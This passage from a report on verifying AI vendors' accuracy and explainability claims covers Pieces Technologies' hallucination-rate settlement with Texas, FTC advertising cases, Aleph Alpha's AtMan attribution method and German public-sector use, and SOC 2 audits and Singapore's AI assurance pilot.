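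Demand for explanations has held up better, since lenders must still give accurate reasons for a refusal. A 2022 circular from the consumer bureau, since withdrawn, also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of their method for finding those reasons. The FinRegLab tests would still be a good way to do that. They need only the lender's own model and past applications, and a bank's validation team could run them on any vendor's product before the bank signs a contract.

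## Pieces Technologies: an error rate challenged by a state attorney general

The Texas attorney general investigated the accuracy claims of Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells hospitals software for summarizing patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than one per 100,000.

Pieces's claim resembles many of those described so far, although the company is not an interpretability lab. Pieces chose the measure, defined the terms and did the calculation on private data, so a hospital had little choice but to trust the result. Unlike "transparent" or "aligned", the claim includes a number, so anyone can work out how much evidence would be needed to support it.

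### Summaries and safety checks

The software condenses up to 6,000 pages of notes, test results and monitor readings into a summary of about 150 words, according to D Magazine. It updates the summary every two minutes. Doctors and nurses use the summary when they hand patients over at the end of a shift, and can paste it into their daily notes. A severe hallucination in the summary might be a drug allergy or an operation that is not in the patient's record.

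Pieces said that a second AI system flags doubtful summaries, its own physicians review them, and the doctor treating the patient can read and edit the text before using it. In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) credited its low error rate partly to human supervision, so the figure probably describes summaries after the company's physicians have corrected them.

That release, from August 2023, put the severe hallucination rate at "less than 0.1%", or 100 per 100,000, and gave it in the headline as "<.001". Pieces said it guaranteed the rate by contract, but did not say what a hospital would receive if the rate was higher. A hospital could invoke the guarantee only if it found the errors, which would take much of the checking the software was meant to save.

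The later claim was 100 times stronger. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces also advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001%, which is again one per 100,000. This figure and the 2023 headline differ only by a percent sign, so a hurried buyer could mistake one for the other. Pieces appears never to have published the counts behind any of these rates.

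### The settlement

The Office of the Texas Attorney General (2024) announced the outcome in a press release that September. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces patient data in real time. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products. The press release does not give a measured error rate, so readers cannot learn from it what the correct figure was.

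The case ended in an *assurance of voluntary compliance*, a written promise that Texas can accept instead of suing. Whenever Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result. It must also make sure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on the summaries. Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but Pieces paid nothing.

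Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reports. In a longer reply in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement. It said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products. It also said that the industry had no standard for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries, and that Pieces had spent several years developing its own.

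The last point is fair, but it also weakens the advertisement. If no standard exists, an error rate means little until the vendor explains how it classifies errors, which the settlement now requires.

The assurance lasts five years, but the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks. Under Texas law, breaking such an assurance is "prima facie evidence" of a violation, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, so the company would have to rebut the charge. The state can also reopen the matter at any time, and hospitals keep their own right to sue.

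### How many summaries someone would have to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of all summaries contain a severe hallucination. If reviewers check *n* summaries at random, the chance that they find none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when np is about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. Finding no errors in 100 summaries therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3%.

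| Summaries checked, no severe error found | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (the 2023 claim) |
| 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 (the claim Texas challenged) |
| 3,000,000 | 1 per million (the company's stated goal in 2023) |

If the reviewers found one severe error among the 300,000 summaries, the limit would rise to about 1.6 per 100,000. They would then need to review about 474,000 summaries in total, with no second error, to support the claim.

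Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test, more than 5.4 million around the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare. But someone has to compare each sampled summary with the patient's record. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AI company Mendel, a trained clinician needed an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary, Clinical Trials Arena reports. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working full time for a year. A 150-word summary should be quicker to check, but even at five minutes each, 300,000 would take 25,000 hours.

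Disproving the claim takes much less work than confirming it. If the true rate were 0.1%, a hospital that checked 3,000 summaries would have an 80% chance of finding at least two severe errors. At the advertised rate, that chance would be about 1 in 2,000. A hospital with a few thousand old summaries and some spare staff time could therefore have caught a large exaggeration by itself.

### What counts as severe

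Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on text generation, argues in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025) that treating hallucination as a yes-or-no matter is too simple, because some errors matter more than others. A patient may get the wrong treatment if a summary wrongly says they were vomiting, but the same error about the patient's wife would probably have no effect.

Vendors decide for themselves which errors count as severe. Abridge, which sells software for writing medical notes, calls an unsupported claim "major" if most clinicians would agree that it would probably harm care if left uncorrected. This definition is sensible, but it depends on predicting harm, and clinicians may disagree. Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, found that experts agreed well on a summary's overall score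 but less on individual items. When the error rate is this low, a few such disagreements can change it substantially. If reviewers reclassified two borderline errors among 300,000 summaries as severe, the upper limit on the rate would rise from 1 to about 2.1 per 100,000.

The unit matters too. TORTUS, another vendor of medical note software, published the counts from a test of GPT-4 on 450 notes of consultations. The same errors give very different rates:

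| What is counted | Per 100 sentences | Per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|
| All hallucinated sentences | 1.5 | 42 |
| Major ones only | 0.6 | 19 |

A vendor could accurately advertise the 0.6 and leave out the 19. The Pieces claim, as Paxton quoted it, has no unit, although the company's earlier release counted errors per summary. The TORTUS figures show how good the checks would have to be to bring a rate like TORTUS's down to one in 100,000. They don't show what Pieces' rate was, because TORTUS used an early 2024 model on a different task, without physicians correcting the output.

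A hallucination rate also leaves out omissions, even dangerous ones such as failing to mention a penicillin allergy. The TORTUS test found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, though TORTUS considers hallucinations the greater clinical risk.

Methods for grading such errors are still developing. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) write that structured methods for assessing the safety risks of AI summaries are limited. They adapt an engineering method in which staff list the ways a system can fail and rank them by danger. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not combine their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

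### Who checks, and which summaries

Reviewers who catch only half of the severe errors must check 600,000 summaries without finding one, instead of 300,000. The Massachusetts study suggests that overlooked errors are a real problem, since Mendel's detection software found hallucinations that human experts had missed. The software also tended to report too many hallucinations, so it can't simply replace the experts.

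Counting doctors' edits is a poor substitute for reviewing the summaries. Nicholas Desai, chief medical officer of Houston Methodist Sugar Land, a hospital that used the software, cited clinicians' "low percentage of edits" as evidence in its favor. Doctors may make few edits because the summaries are right, or because they are busy and trust the computer, a tendency called *automation bias*. NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, now links every fact in its AI summaries to the original note so that doctors can check it quickly, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A hospital could at least count how often doctors use such links.

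The company's own physicians reviewed only the summaries that the second AI system flagged. Suppose that 100 of a million summaries contain a severe hallucination and the system flags 90 of them. The physicians fix those 90, and 10 remain, or one per 100,000. Now suppose the system flags only 50. The physicians find fewer errors than before, so the product looks more accurate to the company, but five times as many errors reach hospital wards. Telling these cases apart requires checking a random sample of the unflagged summaries.

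Summaries of the same patient are also not independent, because if one wrongly lists diabetes, the next may repeat it. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. At that ratio, 300,000 summaries would cover only about 21,600 patients. If errors always lasted for a patient's whole stay, finding no errors in those summaries would support an upper limit of about 14 per 100,000 on the error rate, well above the claimed rate. Goodfire's MAPS test had the same weakness because its thousands of variants came from a few hundred proteins.

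Finally, a buyer needs to know how often doctors make such errors. Pieces compared its rate with studies finding serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patient records. A whole record offers far more room for error than 150 words, so this comparison favors the software. In a fairer comparison, described in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, physicians and language models each wrote accounts of the same 100 hospital stays. The models made more errors overall, especially omissions, but physicians were just as likely to write something resembling a hallucination. If a hospital knew the software's error rate, it could therefore reasonably buy it even if that rate were far above one per 100,000.

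### Evidence published since

Neither Pieces nor its hospitals appear to have published a test of the error rate by December 2026. Pieces Technologies' *Empowering Clinicians and Driving Clinical Workflows with Pieces Inpatient Platform* (2024), a case study from five months before the settlement, reports that the software predicted discharges within a day with an adjusted success rate of 73.7%, compared with 20.5% for the hospital's manual process. That may be valuable to a hospital short of beds, but it has no bearing on whether the summaries are true. The case study also quotes an unnamed "hospital leader" whose praise matches, nearly word for word, what Desai said in the 2023 press release, so the two documents count as one endorsement.

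In September 2025 Smarter Technologies, which sells hospital billing software, announced that it had bought Pieces. By then Pieces' software had produced more than 10 million documents. The announcement gives specific revenue figures, such as an average of $2.5 million a year in new income per 10,000 discharges, but no error rate. In it, the company promises a product "ensuring every note is accurate". Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than the one Texas challenged, but most buyers will read it as ordinary sales talk.

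Better evidence exists for a rival tool that Stanford Medicine built to draft discharge summaries. Stanford tested it on 384 discharges, and doctors used its text in 57% of their final notes, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors. But only 100 of them received detailed safety feedback, so even if reviewers had found no errors, the true error rate could still have been as high as 3%. The Stanford team called this a small pilot and didn't advertise an error rate, which is appropriate for a sample of that size. Similar restraint was appropriate for Goodfire's Alzheimer's result, which came from 25 people.

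### Federal cases with clearer numbers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. It has applied this rule to AI products in cases that make useful comparisons with Pieces:

| Company and product | Claim | What the agency alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces, hospital summaries (Texas, 2024) | Under 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate"; no measured rate published |
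| IntelliVision, facial recognition (FTC, 2024) | No racial or gender bias; trained on millions of faces | No adequate evidence on bias; images of about 100,000 people |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text in independent testing |

Workado is the clearest case. If half the texts are written by people, a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so 53% accuracy is close to useless. The FTC alleged that the detector was built for academic writing but that the company sold it for text of all kinds. The 98% figure might therefore have been roughly right for essays and still misled a customer who wanted to check blog posts. An interpretability vendor could make the same mistake by testing its software on a small image classifier and selling it for language models.

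IntelliVision's claim, "free of bias," was broader but still testable, because it implies that error rates are the same for every group. The FTC didn't have to prove how biased the software was, because the company had to have evidence before it advertised. This makes a claim like Pieces' much easier for a regulator to assess, since it can ask the company for the 300,000 checked summaries instead of checking them itself.

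Both companies settled without paying a fine. They agreed not to make such claims again without reliable evidence.

The FTC continued with this kind of case after the administration changed in January 2025, announcing the Workado settlement that April and making it final in August. But in December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC has treated false numbers like Workado's as ordinary deception, while the Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a product.

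*Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) describes the attorney general also using the law from the Pieces case against other technology companies, including the gaming platform Roblox. Under the state's reading, an old, obscure or subjective statement can break the law even if no consumer relied on it.

### What enforcement can reach

States can bring such cases against AI companies under existing laws that don't mention AI, as McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement* points out. States can also demand internal documents, which customers and academics usually can't. When a claim is based on private hospital data, such a demand may be the only way for an outsider to see the evidence.

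But enforcement comes late. Pieces settled 20 months after Houston Methodist began using the software in January 2023. The settlement also produced no corrected error rate, so a hospital choosing a product in October 2024 knew only that it should distrust the original rate.

Enforcement may also encourage vagueness. A vendor worried about a case like this can pay for a proper test or remove the number from its website, which costs nothing. Texas's broad reading of its law might discourage vague claims, but a state would still find it hard to prove that a model is not "aligned" if the vendor has never said what it is aligned with. Some firms described earlier make promises specific enough to test. Guide Labs, for example, advertises "full training data traceability", while its paper describes a search for similar text. A hospital or bank can make other claims testable by asking for a definition,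 a sample size and an error count, and writing the answers into the contract.

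## Aleph Alpha: explainable AI for German public bodies

Aleph Alpha, a company in Heidelberg, sells German public bodies and industrial firms language models and the software to use them. It has mainly offered these customers a way to see which parts of a document led to an answer, and control over the model and the data. A German state government has to answer questions from its parliament, which publishes the replies. Outsiders can therefore learn more about what these customers bought and what they got than they can about the hospitals that bought from Pieces, which could keep their results private.

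### Public customers and a change of owner

In May 2023 the innovation lab of the state of Baden-Württemberg presented F13, a text assistant built with Aleph Alpha to reduce state employees' workload (Nemitz, 2023, *Integration of artificial intelligence in the administration of Baden-Württemberg*). A new version went live in July 2024. Aleph Alpha (2024) announced it together with a platform for AI applications, which the company would offer to the rest of the German administration. Its partners were GovTech Campus Deutschland and STACKIT, the cloud service of Lidl's owner, the Schwarz Group.

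That October the Federal Employment Agency signed a framework agreement with Aleph Alpha worth €19 million. According to *The Federal Employment Agency concludes framework agreement with Alep Alpha* (Nemitz, 2024), the agency wanted to become the most modern digital service provider in Europe's public sector. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so the agency may have spent less than the full sum.

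F13 is no longer Aleph Alpha's product. According to the government of Rhineland-Palatinate, which was looking at such assistants for its own staff, Aleph Alpha developed the prototype, and the innovation lab then continued F13 as an open-source project while Aleph Alpha pursued a separate cloud product with its two partners (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, 2025). Aleph Alpha has since added a note to its 2024 announcement saying that it no longer helps to develop F13. But when members of Hesse's parliament asked about their own state's assistant in November 2025, they still described F13 as a system developed by Aleph Alpha. Buyers can therefore learn very little about what Aleph Alpha sells now from a whole state's use of F13.

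The funding also looked larger than it was. In late 2023 the company announced a $500 million round with backers including SAP, Bosch and the owner of the Schwarz Group. The following July, the magazine Capital reported that financing of this size had never arrived in that form, according to a passage quoted in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Verwendung von Haushaltsmitteln aus dem Einzelplan 0201 Staatsministerium, Titelgruppe 87 „InnoLab_bw“* (2026). *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the company's total venture funding at about $126 million. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, says that the company has moved from developing frontier models to software for integrating AI, and gives its 2023 revenue as less than €1 million. If the revenue figure is right, the Employment Agency's agreement was worth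 at least 19 times that year's revenue.

Aleph Alpha still trains models, but small ones. In October 2026 it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry that customers can run on infrastructure they control. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that the company has about 200 staff at four sites.

Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, signed an agreement in September 2026 to merge with Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval. The combined firm will use Cohere's name, have head offices in Toronto and Berlin, and keep Heidelberg as a research center. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) calls the merger effectively a takeover. The Schwarz Group is leading a funding round for Cohere of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, at a valuation of about 35.7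 billion. Neither company appears to have announced that the merger is complete.

This complicates the claim of national control. An authority that chose a German supplier will soon have a largely Canadian one, though Cohere (2026) promises "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". A customer is probably better protected if it can run the model on its own servers and replace it when necessary. F13 can work with different models, so a change in Aleph Alpha's ownership should make little difference to it. This kind of control is also fairly easy to check, and easier than explanations, because an auditor can find out where the servers are and read the licence.

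### How AtMan works

Aleph Alpha's best-known contribution to explainability is AtMan, short for attention manipulation. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) present it in *AtMan* as an attribution method that needs little enough computing power to run every time a language model answers. Company co-founder Samuel Weinbach is one of the three lead researchers.

AtMan interferes with the matching scores in a language model's attention layers, which the model turns into weights that add up to 1 before it blends information between tokens:

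1. Run the model normally and record how probable the answer was.
2. Choose one part of the input and multiply its attention scores by 0.1 in every layer, so that the model largely ignores it.
3. Run the model again and record how probable the same answer is now.
4. Restore the scores and repeat the test with the next part.

The method measures the change in *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability and so rises as the answer becomes less likely:

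influence of a part = loss with that part suppressed − loss with nothing suppressed

In the paper's example, the input is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the next word is "fries". The loss starts at 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. Suppressing "burgers" raises the loss to 14.2, a probability of less than one in a million, so "burgers" gets the highest score.

Now suppose an official gives the assistant a benefits letter and asks for the last day on which the recipient can object. The assistant answers "31 May", with a probability of 60% and a loss of 0.51. AtMan suppresses each sentence of the letter in turn, with these invented results:

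| Sentence suppressed | Probability of "31 May" | Loss | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| This letter is dated 4 March. | 66% | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| Your housing benefit will end on 31 May. | 6% | 2.81 | +2.30 |
| The reason is your new job. | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| You can object within one month of the date of this letter. | 48% | 0.73 | +0.22 |

The software would correctly highlight the second sentence as one the answer depends on, since the model would be very unlikely to give that answer without it. But the answer is wrong, because the recipient has until 4 April.

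Suppressing one part at a time fails when the input contains the same information twice. If the letter also had "Benefit ends 31 May" as a heading, the model could get the date from there, and suppressing either mention alone would make it seem unimportant. AtMan therefore has a version that also suppresses tokens whose internal representations closely resemble that of the chosen token. This helps most with images, where one object covers many tokens. It might not suppress a claimant's surname and place of birth together, even if both led the model to the same assumption about the claimant.

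The printed formula can also increase attention to a token it is meant to suppress, because attention scores can be negative. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2, so the token's weight would rise from 0.14 to 0.82 before the model scales the weights to add up to 1. The company's software may treat negative scores differently, but anyone rebuilding the method from the paper should check this.

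AtMan's main advantage is its low memory use. Alternative methods work backward through the network and take roughly twice the memory of an ordinary run. AtMan uses only ordinary runs, but it needs one for each part of the input, so it is slower. Explaining an image of 144 tokens took one to three seconds of computing, about ten times as long as with the main alternative. However, that method could not handle a model of 34 billion parameters within the 80 gigabytes of memory allowed. Suppressing whole paragraphs instead of single tokens cuts the number of runs and makes the highlights easier to read.

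Like DLBacktrace, AtMan doesn't work on rented models with secret weights. In this respect Aleph Alpha's two selling points support each other, since an authority that runs its own model can also inspect its internals.

### The 2023 results

For text, Deiseroth and colleagues used SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about short passages, with the words that answer each question marked by people. They put the questions to GPT-J, a free model with six billion parameters, and tested whether each method gave high scores to the marked words. For images, they used 27,871 pictures in which people had outlined the objects. The table gives mean average precision, which is higher when a method ranks the marked words or areas above the rest.

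| Method | Text (SQuAD) | Images (OpenImages) |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method for transformers | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Input times gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Grad-CAM | Not reported | 55.2 |

AtMan beat the best earlier method on text by one point, although the paper describes it as thoroughly outperforming earlier methods. That earlier method did slightly better than AtMan on overall recall, the share of the marked words that a method finds. AtMan's lead on images is clearer. The researchers also tried SHAP and LIME, but dropped them because they took too long or gave poor results.

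AtMan's evaluation on SQuAD doesn't include a word search, the baseline an official working with text would need. SQuAD's answers are phrases copied from the passage, so searching for the answer would usually find the marked words almost instantly, without access to the model. AtMan would be worth the extra computation only where the answer doesn't appear in the text word for word, or where someone wants to know what the model relied on.

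The benchmark measures agreement with people's markings, so it does not establish what the model relied on either. A method scores high for pointing to where a person would have found the answer, but a faithful explanation would score low if the model had guessed the answer or drawn it from its training. Deiseroth and colleagues reasonably chose simple recall tasks to reduce this problem, but benefits cases often require someone to combine several facts and a rule.

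Later results suggest that the 2023 ranking is not settled. Integrated Gradients came last on text in Aleph Alpha's comparison but easily beat DLBacktrace on text in Lexsi Labs' own test. The order seems to depend heavily on the model, the task and the measure. Model size may also matter, since AtMan's score on images fell from 65.5 with a six-billion-parameter model to 64.8 with a 13-billion version and 63.6 with a 30-billion version. The researchers did not expect explanations to match human judgment better as models grow. An authority that wants to use AtMan with a 2026 model would have to test it again.

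### A source, an influence and a correct answer

Officials are more likely to see another kind of explanation, the source citation. Many assistants search documents for passages related to the question, give those passages to the model, and display them beside the answer. Others look for the most similar passage after the answer is written, much as Guide Labs does with its training data. Either way, the official gets a passage to read, which is more useful than a list of scores.

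A citation shows that a passage resembles the answer or was available to the model, but not that the model used it. Suppose the assistant tells an official that claimants have one month to object, and cites a guidance note on housing benefit. The model may have learned the rule in training, in which case it could have given the same answer without the note. AtMan could test this by suppressing the note. If the answer stayed just as likely, the note was probably not the reason for it.

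AtMan can also expose an influence that no citation would reveal. If suppressing the claimant's name changes a recommendation to ask for more documents, the name is affecting the recommendation when it should not, even if the system cites the correct regulation. This seems to me the strongest case for using such a tool in public administration, though officials would have to check the scores for names and addresses as well as the highlighted passage.

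Neither kind of explanation shows that an answer is correct. For the benefits letter, a search for similar text and AtMan would both point to the sentence containing "31 May", and both would be accurate about what they measure. But that sentence gives the date the payments end, not the deadline for objecting. The explanation can help an official who reads the highlighted sentence carefully enough to notice this, but an official who only checks that the date appears in the letter may trust the wrong answer more than before.

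The correct answer can also depend on something missing from the input. The office may have sent a second letter that extended the deadline, or parliament may have changed the rule since the guidance note was written. AtMan can suppress only parts of the input, and a citation can lead only to a document in the collection. To establish that an answer is correct, a person has to check it against the complete file and the law in force.

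Aleph Alpha evidently does not regard the problem as solved. Deutscher reports that the company recently published a new approach to preventing hallucinations in systems that answer from retrieved documents. Such systems can give false answers even when the model has been supplied with a source.

### What the company and its customers say they gained

Aleph Alpha's own statements now focus on control. Its chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, says AI sovereignty means being able to develop the technology and letting customers decide how to use it. Weinbach says the company tailored Kolibri to German so that the model can reason in that language. The description of the merger still includes explainability, which the deal is supposed to combine with Cohere's reach.

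Björn Beck of Baden-Württemberg's innovation lab gives a customer's view in Bechtle's *To a certain extent, sovereignty is key to protecting our citizens’ data*. Beck calls added value the decisive factor and describes the software that family court judges use to calculate maintenance payments, which no judge would want to do on paper. The interviewer then presents F13 as a similar tool. This comparison makes F13 seem more reliable than it is, because a maintenance calculator applies a fixed formula and anyone can check its results by hand, whereas a language model can summarize one letter correctly and get the next one wrong.

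By July 2026 the state government was listing more benefits. Officials can use F13 with internal data that they may not send to commercial cloud services, so they have less reason to paste it into public chatbots. The state can run the software itself and change suppliers, and several authorities share the cost of development. The government also says that F13 complies with data protection law and the EU AI Act, although the Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. These are all sensible reasons to have the tool, but the list does not include officials being able to see why it gave an answer.

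The last benefit on the list is lower cost. The government estimates that the most common commercial product would cost €26 a month for each of about 51,500 workstations, or €1.34 million a month. It spent €755,000 on developing F13 in 2024 and €1.21 million in 2025. These development figures exclude the cost of running the software, and the estimate for the commercial product assumes a licence for every workstation. The 2025 development spending would have bought licences for about 3,900 people for a year. Whether F13 was cheaper therefore depends on how many people use it, and the government did not give that number.

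### What the public can check

Procurement records show who won a contract and what it may cost, but not whether the purchase worked. heise online's *Federal Employment Agency plans to spend 19 million euros on AI* reports that the agency already had software to check students' certificates for child benefit and to gather job vacancies automatically. So if the agency processes claims faster in a few years, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of the gain came from Aleph Alpha.

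Parliamentary answers go further, but some are much more detailed than others. Hesse's government described its assistant AIGude, which is not an Aleph Alpha product, fairly openly in *KI-Assistenzsystem AI Gude* (Hessischer Landtag, 2025). The table compares that answer with the one on F13.

| | F13 (Baden-Württemberg) | AIGude (Hesse) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Recipients of payments withheld | Sopra Steria |
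| Language model | Not named | Magistral Small, from the French firm Mistral |
| Development cost | €755,000 in 2024; €1.21 million in 2025 | €2.8 million for 2026, plus up to €1 million in options |
| Users' experience | No figures | Survey of 274 pilot users |
| Accuracy of answers | No figures | No figures, but users asked for better answers |
| Effect on decisions | No figures | No figures |

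The member asked what experience the state had had with F13 in each area of use, and the government replied with the benefits described above. It also grouped payments by year and category, citing data protection and confidentiality agreements, so an outsider can't trace them to a supplier. For 2025 the relevant budget line contains only €299,000 of "development services", so most of F13's stated development cost must be under another heading or in another part of the budget.

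Hesse's survey is modest evidence, but useful because it includes complaints. Users liked the interface and training material, and wanted more sources and better answers. The state says it changed the language model and connected more sources in response. The survey can't show how often answers were wrong, because users notice only some errors.

Such answers can also be very slow. The Hessian members submitted their questions in November 2025 and got the reply the following October. Meanwhile, another set of questions, in Hessischer Landtag (2026), covered how many people used AIGude, how often they logged in, how many requests they made and how much time they saved. Those are the right questions for judging cost, and Baden-Württemberg's parliament could ask them about F13. Claims about saved time need particular care. In Menhard (2026), *„Das sind Annahmen, die sich schwer belegen lassen“*,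 the digital policy expert Stefan Kaufmann says it is hard to substantiate the promise that the federal government's own AI software will speed up administrative work.

Auditors have access to more information than members of parliament. Baden-Württemberg's audit office, the Rechnungshof, reviews whether the administration spends money properly and economically, and its 2025 report contains 20 such reviews (*Wegweiser zum Jahresbericht 2025*, 2025). A review of an AI assistant could establish the cost per active user, but it would provide little evidence about the assistant's explanations unless the auditors also sampled answers and compared them with the files.

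None of the government answers mentions AtMan or reports that officials looked at an explanation, used one to catch an error or made a better decision because of one. The 2023 paper's main experiments did not involve officials. A state could test whether the explanations help, using its own staff and at little cost. It could give 60 officials the same 50 letters with the assistant's answers, ten of which are wrong, and show the highlighted passages to only half of the officials. If that half caught more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones, the test would show that the explanations help.

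Outsiders can do part of this without permission. F13 is open source, so a university could install it with a free language model, give it invented benefits letters with known answers, and count the errors. It could also run AtMan on the same model and count how often the sentence AtMan highlights is the one a caseworker needs.

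## Assurance, certificates and insurance: checks that can be bought

A bank or public authority that can't test a vendor's product itself can pay someone else to check it. An auditor can certify the vendor, a specialist firm can test the product, or an insurer can promise to pay if the product fails. All three have some reason to be more careful than the vendor's sales staff, but they check different things, and a buyer can easily assume that a certificate covers more than the certifier examined.

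### Goodfire's security certificate

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for SOC 2 audits, in which an accounting firm examines how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. A Type I audit assesses whether the company's controls are well designed on a given date. A Type II audit also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might pick 20 employees who left during that period and check whether the company closed their accounts on time.

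Goodfire has passed a SOC 2 Type II audit. Its *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that the auditor found no exceptions (cases where a control failed to work as described). Anyone can download a summary, called a SOC 3 report, and potential customers can request the full report.

Such an audit is useful because a bank that wants Goodfire to study its credit model may have to hand over the model's weights and thousands of loan files, and a leak could do more harm than a poor explanation. But the auditor doesn't have to run a probe or examine any SAE features, so a vendor could pass without exceptions even if all its explanations were wrong, if it kept its data secure. Goodfire correctly presents the audit only as evidence of security.

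### Singapore pairs users of AI with testers

The AI Verify Foundation is a nonprofit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. In February 2025 the two launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organizations that had built or deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The 33 participants included banks, a European insurer and a public hospital, and about half were based in Singapore.

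Each application had to be in use or close to it, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. The organization whose application was tested decided which risks mattered most, according to the main report by AI Verify Foundation (2025). Some organizations also found their own tester, while the foundation matched others with one. Testers looked for inaccurate output in 15 of the 17 applications, but looked for a lack of transparency to users in at most one.

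The foundation also published case studies. One (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes how the consultancy PwC tested a Standard Chartered tool that drafts emails to wealth-management clients. The bank gave PwC the tool's instructions, 20 invented client profiles with two drafts for each, email templates and extracts from its market views. The two firms then invented more clients, including unusual ones. Bank staff ran the tool themselves and sent PwC the drafts.

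An LLM judge checked each draft against the client data for invented or contradictory statements. PwC also turned the tool's instructions into a checklist, with items such as avoiding promises to the client, and had the judge mark which items each draft met. Human experts scored some drafts so that PwC could compare their scores with the judge's. That comparison is a good safeguard, but a checklist drawn from the instructions can only show whether the model followed them, so it would miss anything the bank forgot to forbid.

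A case study by AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes how SoftServe, a software consultancy, tested a tool at Changi General Hospital. The tool uses a language model to read reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extract eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommend follow-up under US guidelines. SoftServe tested it on about 100 anonymized past reports for which the hospital's staff and specialists had written the correct answers. It checked the extracted facts and the recommendations separately, and wrote the guidelines as a short program to see whether each recommendation followed from the facts.

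Checking the facts separately from the recommendations caught errors that a test of recommendations alone would have missed, because some recommendations were right even though the facts were wrong. Suppose a patient should come back early if they have either a large polyp or many polyps. If a patient has both, and the model gets the size right but miscounts the polyps, its recommendation is still correct, but the same mistake could harm the next patient, who has many small polyps.

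| | Standard Chartered and PwC | Changi General Hospital and SoftServe |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Invented clients | About 100 real reports |
| Source of the right answers | Client data and the tool's instructions | Hospital staff and medical specialists |
| Who or what graded | LLM judge, with human checks on some drafts | Fixed rules in a program |
| Staff time, both sides | About 620 hours | About 30 hours |
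| Published results | None | None |

The hospital's test took about a twentieth of the time and was probably more informative, because polyp counts can be marked right or wrong, unlike emails, which can be poor in many ways. But SoftServe didn't test exactly the version that doctors would use, because the hospital had altered its prompt slightly to make the output easier to grade. SoftServe also skipped a planned check that the experts' own answers followed the guidelines. And 100 reports are too few to rule out rare errors, as the arithmetic on Pieces' summaries showed. The case study suggests that 1,000 might be necessary to predict accuracy in real use.

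### What stayed confidential

Clients of the bank and patients of the hospital can't find out how well either tool did. PwC and Standard Chartered write that the test revealed "strengths and ambiguities" but keep the findings confidential. IMDA and the foundation didn't ask for the results of any of the 17 tests, so they may not know how many applications did badly. Not asking was reasonable for a project meant to work out how to test, and more organizations probably joined because of it. But it means taking part in the pilot is not evidence that a product works.

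Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. In five cases, confidentiality or security rules limited what testers could see, and in four the testers lacked a detailed record of the steps inside the application. In three, the same input gave different answers on different runs. Most testers used a few hundred test cases. PwC and the bank spent considerable time on contracts and internal risk reviews before they could start.

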